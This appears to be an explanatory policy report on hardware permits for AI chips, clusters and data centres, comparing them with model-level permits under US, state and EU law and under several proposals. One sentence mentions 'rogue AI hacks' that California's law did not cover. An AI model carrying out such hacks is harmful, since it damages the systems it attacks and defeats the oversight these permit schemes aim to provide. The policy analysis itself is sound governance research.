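# Hardware permits for AI: what licensing chips and data centres could add to permits for models

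## AI chips, data centres and the rules that now apply to models

A hardware permit for artificial intelligence (AI) would be government permission for a company to own, assemble or run a large number of the chips that train and run AI models. Proponents usually propose it alongside software-level permits, which cover training a model, holding the finished model or releasing it. No general scheme of hardware permits appears to be in force anywhere, but several governments regulate the companies that build the most capable models, and the United States controls the export of AI chips, so a hardware permit would add to existing law.

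### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once, whereas an ordinary computer processor works through a few streams of instructions quickly. Most of the computation in a modern AI model is multiplying big grids of numbers, which AI chips do in parallel. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was first made to draw video-game images. Google designs its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

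Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, are far too large for a single chip. Operators therefore put several chips in a server, stack servers in racks and connect the racks with very fast cables to form a cluster, in which thousands of chips can work on one task. A data centre is the building that houses the cluster, with its power supply and cooling, and the largest ones draw hundreds of megawatts. Clusters and data centres do not always correspond one to one. One data centre can hold several clusters for different customers, and Google trained an early Gemini model on chips in more than one data centre.

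Different companies design, make, own and use the chips. Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures Nvidia's most advanced designs, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The big buyers are cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which use some of the chips and rent out the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading model developers, have rented much of their computing power from cloud companies. The operator of a cluster and the developer of the model on it are therefore often separate companies, and a permit for one does not automatically cover the other. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), Heim, Anderljung and colleagues found the supply chain most concentrated in design, manufacturing equipment and fabrication, and still significantly concentrated among the companies that rent out chips. This concentration is one reason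 they thought regulating computing power, or compute, was workable.

### Training, inference and how to count them

Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's outputs are good enough. The result is essentially a very large file. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs. Anyone who has the weights can do it, and serving one user takes far fewer chips than training did.

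The same chips can be used for training and inference, but the network traffic differs. Heim and colleagues note that inference clusters need a constant internet connection to their users, whereas training clusters mostly read data stored on site. The distinction has become less clear since they wrote, because developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning. Much of this training consists of inference, since the model produces huge numbers of trial answers and learns from the ones that score well.

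Two units with confusingly similar names measure computation. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic operation, and a count of FLOP measures the total calculation in a job. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations a chip or cluster can do each second, so FLOP relates to FLOP/s as miles relate to miles per hour.

Take 10^26 FLOP, the line that several laws use. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can do roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak for this kind of work, and a real training run might get 40% of that. One chip would then need

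10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds,

or about 8,000 years. Thirty thousand of them would need a little over three months. Newer chips are several times faster and shorten this accordingly. For a sense of how quickly the numbers move, Heim and colleagues put the growth in compute for the leading training runs at a factor of 350 million over thirteen years.

Laws on models generally use FLOP as their measure because they apply to a training run. A rule on hardware would have to use capacity instead, measured in chips, FLOP/s or megawatts.

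### Reporting, registration and permits

The lightest duty in common use is reporting, which requires a company to tell the public or a regulator what it has done. An audit duty also requires an outsider to check that report.

To register, a company files its name and some other details before it acts, and may have to pay a fee. If the form is complete, the regulator has no ground to refuse it, and the company can go ahead. If the law instead requires a permit (also called a licence, with the same meaning here), the company must apply and cannot lawfully act until an official approves.

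Registration and permits are easy to confuse because a statute can phrase both as "no one may do X without Y". The requirement is a permit if an official can withhold Y, and registration if the company can produce Y by itself.

A government can also have the power to stop an activity that is already under way. This power puts the burden on the government, which has to find the danger first and then justify the stop order. Under a permit system, the applicant has to make the case for going ahead.

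### State and European law

Three US states have passed laws on frontier developers. The trade news site The Paypers describes the first two in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the third in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The EU's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, which sets heavier duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26.

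| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties on developers | Legal form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publishing and reporting |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027; registration already open | Register, publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Registration, publishing and reporting |
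| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Publishing, reporting and audit |
| EU AI Act, models above 10^25 FLOP | Duties began in August 2025 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the weights | Notification, reporting and risk management |

The last column contains no permits. The European law comes closest. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it, and the Commission can later order a model off the market. But the developer does not have to wait for an answer before training or releasing a model.

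### The US review of models before release

The federal position is much less clear. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of hacking ability. The compute behind a model plays no stated part in that decision. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". Under section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit.

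The arrangement is therefore voluntary, at least on paper. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this could leave a gap in coverage if major developers decline to take part. A commentary in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a compulsory version would have needed authority from an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress, so the administration could hardly have gone further by order alone.

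Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department relied on existing law to send Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before the company gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the legal basis as a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a rule against diversion to foreign military intelligence. Both were strained grounds for the requirement. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated remote use over the internet as an export, although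 it had told companies the opposite in 2009, 2011 and 2014. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. DW reported that the whole requirement ended about three weeks after it began. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announcing that "a license is no longer required". For those weeks the United States had a true permit on a model, though its legal scope was narrow because it covered transfers to foreigners and not training.

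*What Should Be Done* (2026), a post on the blog of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued in June that the voluntary review had become a permit in practice. It cited the Fable episode and OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also uses the phrase "de facto" licensing. This argument is reasonable for June, because a developer that had just seen the government take a rival's product offline had a strong reason to agree to a request. It is harder to assess for the months since, because the White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework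 for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, when Conner wrote. A permit normally comes with criteria that an applicant can read and a decision that it can appeal, and outsiders cannot tell whether this system has either.

### The federal drafts

Congress has two related texts before it. One is the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which its sponsors released in June as a discussion draft to get comments before formally introducing it. Sections 111 to 113 cover transparency, independent audits and whistleblowers. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* confirms that the draft requires disclosure and audits but not government approval before release. The draft would also block state laws on frontier model development for three years, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill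 Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports.

The second text is a bill proper, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger draft. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Its duties rise with the size of the developer:

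- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model no later than its release, and must report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and register.
- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also hire a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months.

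The registration clause requires only a fairly weak form of registration, though its wording resembles a permit's. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and the clause gives officials no power to refuse it. The penalty is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for companies that have by definition spent at least $1 billion. A newcomer also gets 90 days to file after it first qualifies, and it cannot qualify until it has begun to train a frontier model. On the 30,000 chips in the earlier calculation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would be nearly finished by the end of those 90 days.

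The bill creates one true licence, for the verifiers. An official must find that an applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its testing plan is adequate, and must revoke the licence if certain failures are discovered. Developers would instead be subject to stop orders. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so a repeat of the June letter would be difficult, at least if catastrophic risk were the stated reason.

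The bill would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it, which is an odd choice if better methods keep making smaller training runs more capable. It would also bar states from setting their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk, and it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

None of this is close to becoming law. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking page, listed no action beyond the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

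The bill also barely regulates hardware. A cloud company could own a hundred thousand AI chips and rent them all to a frontier developer without having to file anything with the government under the bill. The rules on emergency orders come closest to covering cluster operators, because they bind anyone who knows of an order and acts together with the developer in the suspended work. A cloud company that kept a forbidden training run going could presumably be bound by them, but only after the Secretary had found the danger and issued the order.

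## What a hardware permit is and what it would license

A hardware permit would require a company to get government approval before it owned, assembled or operated AI hardware above a set size. The permit could apply to a chip, a cluster, a building or a company, and each option would leave some hardware uncovered. Who needs the permit also depends on whether the rule covers owning, assembling or operating the hardware. Financing companies sometimes own chips and lease them to the operator, so a rule about ownership could require the lender to get the permit, even though it doesn't run the chips.

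### Chips, clusters, sites and operators

A permit for each chip would cover it from sale to scrapping. With no minimum quantity, a company could not avoid the rule by buying a few chips at a time. But manufacturers sell AI chips by the million, and one chip would need thousands of years to train a frontier model. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an unsigned proposal from about 2023, points out that people also use such chips one or two at a time, for purposes such as video games. It would therefore license only a "critical mass" of chips, for example more than 1,000.

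A cluster permit comes closest to covering what regulators worry about, which is enough linked chips to train or run a powerful model. But a cluster has no natural boundary. Its extent depends on cables and software, and an operator can extend it by linking two groups of chips that used to work separately.

A site permit would avoid that problem, because a data centre has an address and a power supply, and an inspector can visit it. But the building may contain several companies' clusters, or only part of one cluster.

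Under an operator permit, the regulator would approve a company, much as a banking regulator approves a bank. The permit would still apply when the company opened new sites or bought more chips, but the regulator might never look at a particular machine. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) treats chip makers, cloud providers and developers as separate targets for regulation. An operator permit would apply mostly to cloud providers, plus any developers that run their own chips.

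Abbas's *Dawn of the Data Centres* describes Saudi rules from August 2023 that cover anyone providing data-centre services to others in the kingdom. The rules aim to improve service and ensure fair competition, so they are not a hardware permit in the sense used here. They apparently would not cover a company that ran a huge cluster only for its own models.

Four awkward cases show how much depends on the choice.

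| Case | Chip permit | Cluster permit | Site permit | Operator permit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cloud company rents chips to a developer | Applies to the cloud company for every chip | Applies to the cloud company for the cluster | Applies to whoever runs the building, possibly a landlord | One permit covers the cloud company and all its rentals |
| One cluster spans three sites | Covers it | Covers it if the definition adds linked sites together | Misses it if each site is below the threshold | Covers it if the threshold uses the company's total |
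| A cluster doubles in size after approval | Each new chip needs a permit | Requires a new application if the permit names the hardware | Old permit continues unless it limits capacity | Old permit continues without a new review |
| A data centre does only inference | Covers it | Covers it unless the rule mentions training | Covers it unless the rule mentions training | Covers it unless the rule mentions training |

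Suppose a cloud company rents 30,000 chips to a developer. The company controls the machines but may know little about the model being trained on them, and the developer who knows the model may never enter the building. Drafters generally make checking customers a condition of the cloud company's permit. The unsigned proposal also wants the licence holder to monitor its chips and report any large training run. These rules work less well if the developer rents 10,000 chips from each of five companies, because none of them can observe more than a fifth of the work. Splitting a training run this way is inefficient when the chips have to exchange data constantly. It is much easier for reinforcement learning, where separate groups of chips can produce trial answers independently.

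If a site needed a permit only above 1,000 chips, an operator could put 400 in each of three buildings and have 1,200 in total without a site permit. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, had this gap in its reporting rule, which counted only machines in a single data centre. A pending bill on environmental reports instead applies to any large facility "or connected group", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

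A hardware permit would need to define "connected". If common ownership is enough, a retailer with twenty unrelated server rooms may need a permit. Requiring a network fast enough to train one model would target AI training more precisely, but officials would have to revise the rule whenever developers learned to train over slower links.

A permit for a named set of hardware would require a new application when the operator made a substantial change. The definition of "substantial" would matter a lot, because an operator that adds 5% a month doubles its cluster in a little over fourteen months, though each addition looks small. Regulators could address this by measuring growth against the size on the original permit. They could also approve a maximum in advance, so that a company building in stages applied once for 100,000 chips and installed them over two years.

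An operator can also double its FLOP/s without adding chips, by replacing each chip with one twice as fast. Its electricity bill might not change either. A permit that limits only the number of chips would allow this. But a rule that treated every replacement as a change would also cover routine repairs, since chips in a big cluster fail all the time.

A permit may be justified even for a data centre that only does inference, which means running a model to produce answers. The operator could usually turn the same chips to training, and much of modern training consists of inference anyway. An exemption would therefore rest on the operator's description of its own work, which could become false overnight. An inference site also holds a copy of the model weights, so it needs protection against theft about as much as a training site does. A reasonable compromise would be a permit that records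 the declared use and requires further approval before any training, provided the regulator can tell training from inference.

### The 2024 model bill

The Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy organisation in Washington, has published a full draft law that includes a hardware permit. It announced the text, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, on 9 April 2024 in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The draft was meant for legislators to borrow from, and it would have created a new federal agency to run the permit system.

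According to *RTFB*, a section-by-section review by the blogger thezvi, the bill required separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the model weights, and deployment of what it called "high-concern" AI. A company that built a cluster, trained one model on it and released that model would have needed all four. Substantially extending the cluster would have required a fifth application, and substantially changing the model could have required three more.

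A government could issue one licence instead of separate permits. An article in Lawfare describes the number of licences as a choice, and one of its options is a single licence before development begins, with conditions that continue through training and deployment. That would mean less paperwork for a developer that owns its chips, but a cloud company that develops no models would have no licence to apply for. Separate permits solve this by giving the owner of the hardware its own application and duties.

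The hardware permit covered one specific collection of hardware, and the holder had to apply again to change or add to it substantially. In the doubling case, the operator would have needed new approval. thezvi thought the rule sensible if the process was fast and cheap for applicants with no problems, but doubted that a government agency would approve trivial changes quickly and still scrutinise the risky ones. The bill did include a fast-track form of less than two pages for specialised uses such as weather forecasting and fraud detection.

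Officials would have scored an application for hardware on three plans:

- how the applicant would identify its customers and control what they did;
- how it would secure its systems against hackers;
- how it would prevent physical theft.

None of these requires the official to understand the model. A competent inspector can check locks, access logs and customer records today. An applicant for a training permit, by contrast, had to predict what its model would be able to do, explain why that was safe and say when it would halt the run. The criteria for deployment included evidence that the system was "robustly aligned", meaning it would reliably pursue the goals its developers intended, and nobody knows how to show this convincingly for a frontier model. The unsigned proposal makes the same comparison, describing hardware licensing as administrative effort on well-understood equipment and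 model licensing as a complex problem at the leading edge of research.

The narrow criteria also limit what the hardware permit could achieve by itself. A data centre with good security and thorough customer records would score highly even if one of its customers was training a model recklessly. Under the 2024 bill, the training permit was meant to catch that customer.

Besides the hardware criteria, the bill had general scoring factors, including the applicant's insurance, plans for detecting incidents, resources and reputation. Officials could also demand precautions such as outside audits and limits on the use of compute. thezvi worried that scoring reputation would let the agency shut out newcomers or people the government disliked. The concern applies to hardware as much as to models, and perhaps more, because a new cloud company has little reputation to score and might have to commit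 billions of dollars before learning the result.

### How an owner would know it needed the 2024 permit

The bill defined high concern in terms of AI systems. A system qualified if it had at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or if it was at or very near the frontier of AI development. Chips have no such capabilities until somebody runs a model on them, so an owner could not tell from its hardware alone whether it needed a permit.

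The easiest case is a developer about to train a frontier system on its own cluster. It would know from its plan for the model that the system was meant to be at the frontier, and could apply for the hardware and training permits together. A cloud company would depend on its customer to tell it that a frontier system was planned.

The bill would have required anyone training a "medium-concern" system, initially one using at least 10^24 FLOP, to register by filing a plan beforehand. The plan had to name the people responsible, the maximum compute, the purpose, and the place of training, including any cloud services. The agency would therefore have had a list of the data centres where a high-concern model might appear. But whoever trained the model had to file the plan, and a different company might own the chips.

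Some owners would have learned only in the middle of a training run that they needed a hardware permit. The developer of a medium-concern system had to test it every month. If it scored 80% on any of certain benchmarks, it counted as high-concern, and the developer had to stop training and report. The developer would then presumably have had to wait for a training permit, and the owner for a hardware permit, while an expensive cluster stood idle or did other work.

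The bill's thresholds may have been meant to settle this with numbers. thezvi mentions that the permit section has thresholds for high concern, which the head of the agency would review by 1 September each year, but gives no figure for hardware. The bill had a separate section on tracking "high performance" AI hardware, and thezvi wanted to know what counted there too. *The Dawn of Regulation*, a summary of the bill, describes the tracking as a self-reporting system. The agency could learn from self-reporting who had the chips, but owners could not learn from it whether they had to apply for a permit before switching them on.

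The unsigned proposal's limit of 1,000 chips is cruder but better on this point, because an owner can count its chips before buying more, and a bank can count them before lending. However, the rule also applies to companies whose chips will never be used for a dangerous model, such as a weather service with a large cluster. Under the 2024 approach, the weather service could ignore the hardware permit or use the fast track. A combined rule seems workable, in which a chip count or a FLOP/s figure determines who must apply and owners with harmless uses fill in a short form.

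Jules Robins, who volunteered to read the bill at thezvi's request, raised a different objection to relying on hardware. Robins pointed to recent work by Google suggesting that developers might train a frontier model without gathering specialised chips in one place. thezvi agreed that this could eventually make compute impossible to monitor, but expected such training to remain inefficient, and hard to scale up to dangerous models, for some time. If Robins is right, developers could spread training across thousands of sites rather than three, and a permit for a specific collection of hardware would cover very little of it.

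### What the 2025 version changed

A year later the Center for AI Policy (2025) released a successor, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. It would exempt developers that spent less than $1 billion on training, and makers of narrow AI with limited applications. Independent auditors would examine a frontier system, and a new federal office would review their findings before issuing a deployment permit. The office could demand more safeguards.

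The announcement describes minimum standards for AI data centres in physical security, cybersecurity and customer checks, the three subjects that officials would have scored in 2024. But neither the announcement nor Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) mentions a hardware permit. The announcement mentions permits only for deployment, and *Model Legislation* lists "hardware monitoring" separately from permitting based on private audits.

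A minimum standard would work differently from a permit, even if the requirements were identical. An operator could open its data centre once it believed that it met the standard, and the government would have to find any failure afterwards. This would cost honest operators less, because their clusters would not sit idle while they waited for approval. It would give less protection against an operator that had misjudged its security or was lying about it.

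A developer can easily tell whether the $1 billion exemption applies, since it knows what it spends. A cloud company does not necessarily know what its customer spends elsewhere, and a data centre has no training budget of its own. Even if the exemption works well for model permits, the owner of a cluster could not use it to determine whether it needed a hardware permit.

Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* page calls the 2025 text "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing, but also describes it as something like the minimum needed to protect humanity. The Center invites congressional offices to use whichever parts they want. The hardware security standards would be easy to separate from the rest and pass on their own.

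### ControlAI's compute licence

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated brief for American policymakers from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes three kinds of licence. A training licence would apply to models above 10^25 FLOP, and an application licence to products that developers build on a licensed model. Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence once their capacity passed 10^17 FLOP/s.

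The compute licence is a hardware permit that depends only on capacity, so owners can work out in advance whether they need one. A data centre with enough capacity needs a licence even if it only runs inference. Licensees would have to track their hardware and check their customers, to stop people from using large amounts of computing power for unregulated AI development.

The figure is very low, however. At the H100's peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, 10^17 FLOP/s is about a hundred chips, or some thirteen of the eight-chip servers in which they usually come. A data centre just above that line, running at 40% of its peak, would take

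10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 10^17) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds,

or about eight years, to finish a run large enough to need the training licence. Plenty of universities and small cloud companies would therefore need a licence for hardware that could not realistically train a regulated model. ControlAI could reply that a low line leaves less room for splitting a cluster into unlicensed pieces. To match the 30,000 chips of the earlier example, an evader would need some 300 unlicensed sites.

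The wording is less clear about what the licence covers. A cloud provider is a company and a data centre is a place, so the 10^17 threshold could apply to everything a provider runs or to one building. Three medium-sized sites run by the same company would count together under the first reading and separately under the second. Unlike the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, the brief also has no rule on expansion, so an operator could apparently obtain its licence with a hundred chips and keep it after growing to a hundred thousand.

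### The 2025 proposal for continuous licensing

In its advice on President Trump's AI Action Plan, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of advanced AI, instead proposed a licence that would expire unless the authorities kept renewing it (Van Beek, 2025, *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, would run the system for clusters of advanced chips above "a defined computational threshold". Authorised servers would send regular renewal signals. If a check failed, or if a chip detected that it was outside its approved area, the chip would stop working.

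A permit under the 2024 bill stayed valid until the holder changed its hardware, but Van Beek's licence lapses by default, which he compares to a dead man's switch. His proposal simplifies the doubling case, since added chips would receive no signal until the Bureau approved them. It also simplifies the three-site case if the approved area can include all three sites. The proposal does not specify whether the chip's owner, the cloud company or the developer would hold the licence, so the renting case remains unsettled.

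Van Beek's proposal shares some of the 2024 bill's ambiguity about what triggers a licence. He introduces the licence as one for chips that power "RESTRICT" models, his term for a small class of models too dangerous to share with adversaries, but then applies it to clusters above a certain size, which he doesn't specify. An expert body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology would decide which models count as RESTRICT models, considering how useful they are for cyberattacks and biological weapons. If a cluster must meet both conditions to need a licence, a cloud company again has to know what its customer is running. If size alone is enough, the licence would cover many clusters that have nothing to do with RESTRICT models.

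It would also matter a great deal how often the licence had to be renewed. *Keep the Future Human* describes a metered version, in which a user gets permission for a certain amount of training or inference and then has to obtain more. If the amounts are small, the user is renewing almost continuously, and the authority can turn a model off by withholding the next permission. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), citing Van Beek's proposal, describes a looser arrangement for sites without a constant connection, where the chip checks its licence offline and the operator renews it periodically. Daily renewal would make every large data centre's service to its customers depend on a government server, so a fault in the server could take down lawful businesses. Yearly renewal would avoid that, but an operator could complete several training runs before its licence expired.

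Automatic renewal would also weaken the case for calling this a permit. If the server sends the signal to every untampered chip in the right place, the system is a technical check on location. It is a full permit only if an official can withhold the signal because of what the operator is doing.

Van Beek wanted the President to create the system by executive order, and he proposed it in a section of the document on keeping American technology from adversaries. That explains why he chose an export agency and emphasized location. It also makes the legal basis for licensing domestic clusters doubtful. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, counted the export regulations among the more promising existing powers, but concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models and critical hardware would almost certainly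 require new legislation.

### Planning permission and environmental rules

Most large data centres already need approval from local authorities. Law firm Clifford Chance's *Strategic AI Infrastructure* describes AI data centres as defined "as much by site constraints as by compute". Planning permission, or zoning approval in the United States, covers matters such as noise, traffic and land use. A refusal can stop a company from building a cluster on that site, but the company can apply in another county, and planners have no reason to consider who will rent the chips. After the data centre is built, the operator can usually replace its chips with much faster ones without new planning approval.

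Environmental reporting is lighter still, since it requires no approval. Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, H.R. 9183, in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would require AI facilities or connected groups of facilities above 50 megawatts to report yearly to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whether they do training or inference. The EPA would publish the reports, except for confidential business information. It could penalize reports more than six months late, though the bill doesn't specify an amount. The 2024 version would have made reporting voluntary.

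Fifty megawatts would supply roughly 35,000 H100s, if each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling. A cluster of that size could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in under three months, quite possibly before its first annual report was due. The reports would still give a hardware regulator a useful public list of big AI sites. However, they would cover environmental impacts, and the bill does not require operators to describe their chips, customers or security.

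In September the House also passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, by 417 votes to 3. The bill would direct state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats blocked it on a 57-to-43 vote. The House vote shows that members of Congress can agree on data centres when the subject is household electricity bills, but under the bill a company that paid for its upgrades could still install any chips it wanted.

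### Caps on a developer's compute

A cap limits how much compute a developer may use for some purpose, wherever the chips are and whoever owns them. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that on 7 December 2026 State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would set such a cap, with Attorney General Rob Bonta among its sponsors. The bill would limit the compute that large frontier developers use to build more capable systems. It would also require them to publish independently verified monthly reports on how they divide their compute between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers.

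The state's Office of Emergency Services could set compute limits, require that a minimum share of compute go to reducing risk, and delay or restrict a developer's internal use of models that automate AI research. Before doing any of this, it would have to make regulatory findings and review less burdensome options. The government would therefore have to justify intervening, as with the stop orders in the FRONTIER Act.

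The two kinds of rule would also affect different companies. Under Becker's bill, as reported, a developer could own 200,000 chips without permission, so long as it kept the compute for building more capable systems below the cap. A cloud company with the same number of chips and no models of its own would not have to file reports. A hardware permit would require both companies to apply, and might then let the developer use every chip for training. A government could combine the two rules by writing a cap into the permit, as the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have allowed with its compute usage limits. For a rented cluster, the cloud company would then have to keep its customer under the limit and measure the customer's training separately from the customer's other work.

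## What hardware permits would add to software-level permits

An official inspecting a data centre under the 2024 model bill would have checked its locks and customer records, and learned almost nothing about the models running there. Proponents of hardware permits still expect them to make software-level permits work better, for four reasons that are each partly right. Software-level permits depend on developers coming forward. Regulators can find, count and withhold chips much more easily than code and model weights. A hardware check can come before anyone has spent the money or trained the model. And a government can withdraw a permit, but nobody can recall a model that other people have copied.

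### Developers have to come forward

A regulator can notice very little about a training run, because it is just one more job on chips that are already in place. A training permit therefore works only if the developer applies for it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that governments often rely on AI companies to report on themselves, and that companies have growing incentives to obscure the results.

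*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) tries to reduce this dependence with a lighter scheme, in which developers would register frontier models before releasing them to the public. A developer that failed to register would pay a percentage of its annual turnover, and other companies would have to check that a model was registered before using it. This check gives customers a reason to watch developers, but it doesn't cover models that have no customers.

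California's SB 53 shows the same weakness. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of releasing new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing. The group could make this accusation because OpenAI had announced the models. The law didn't cover the first hacks by rogue AI, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

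A regulator doesn't need hardware permits to identify the handful of companies that can train a frontier model, but it can know who they are without knowing what they are training. Before President Biden's 2023 executive order, the US government typically learned of a new frontier model from the public announcement, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

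A hardware permit also requires an application, so it still depends on the applicant's honesty, but it involves more people. A company that builds a large cluster has to deal with a chip seller and an electricity supplier, and either could tell a regulator about the cluster. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company has its own permit to lose, and will usually value that permit above any one customer. The argument is weaker for a cloud company that built its data centres for a single developer, because their interests are nearly the same.

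### Chips can be found, counted and withheld

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Large clusters are detectable. For example, an Amazon machine with 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling. Chips are excludable, meaning that their holder can keep others from using them. They are quantifiable, since a regulator can count them and look up their speed. Finally, they come from a very concentrated supply chain.

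Data and algorithms mostly lack these properties. Anyone who has downloaded a published method can share it for free, and the original owner still has it. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

The paper rates a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability, medium on excludability, and high on concentration. The last two ratings seem right, because a developer can keep its weights on guarded servers, and few companies have frontier weights. As long as that remains true, a government can control a model fairly well by giving orders to its developer. The difference between chips and weights matters most after the weights have leaked or the developer has published them.

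Sastry and colleagues concede that an operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, although nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer when they wrote. The more serious problem is that even when a regulator finds a data centre, the regulator can't tell from the outside whether the chips are training a frontier model, serving a chatbot or forecasting the weather. Learning that requires the operator's help, and a permit gives the operator a reason to help.

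A developer might also avoid large sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that about $31 million of hardware, spread over sites smaller than any proposed reporting threshold, could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Doing the same at 10^26 FLOP would cost about $3.8 billion, which makes this approach much less attractive for the largest models.

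### A check before the money and the model

Governments usually penalise companies after they have done something wrong. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) think this is probably appropriate for many problems with AI. They would reserve advance checks for cases such as catastrophes, where the harm is too large for anyone to pay for afterwards.

California's response to an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is an example of enforcement after the fact. The attorney general announced a formal investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Such an investigation may well deter other companies, but it cannot undo the incident.

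A deployment permit also comes rather late, because by then the model exists and somebody could steal it. Training permits and hardware permits both come before the model exists, so the main advantage of a hardware permit over a training permit is that it can come before the operator has bought the chips.

Rahman puts the price of an H100 at $25,000 and roughly doubles that to cover the servers and the rest of the cluster, so a cluster of 30,000 chips would cost about $1.5 billion. A company loses little if an official refuses it a permit before it orders the chips. Once they are installed, the company has $1.5 billion at stake, although it could resell the chips or put them to other work, and the official will find it much harder to refuse. This is a reason to require a permit to assemble a cluster rather than a permit to operate one.

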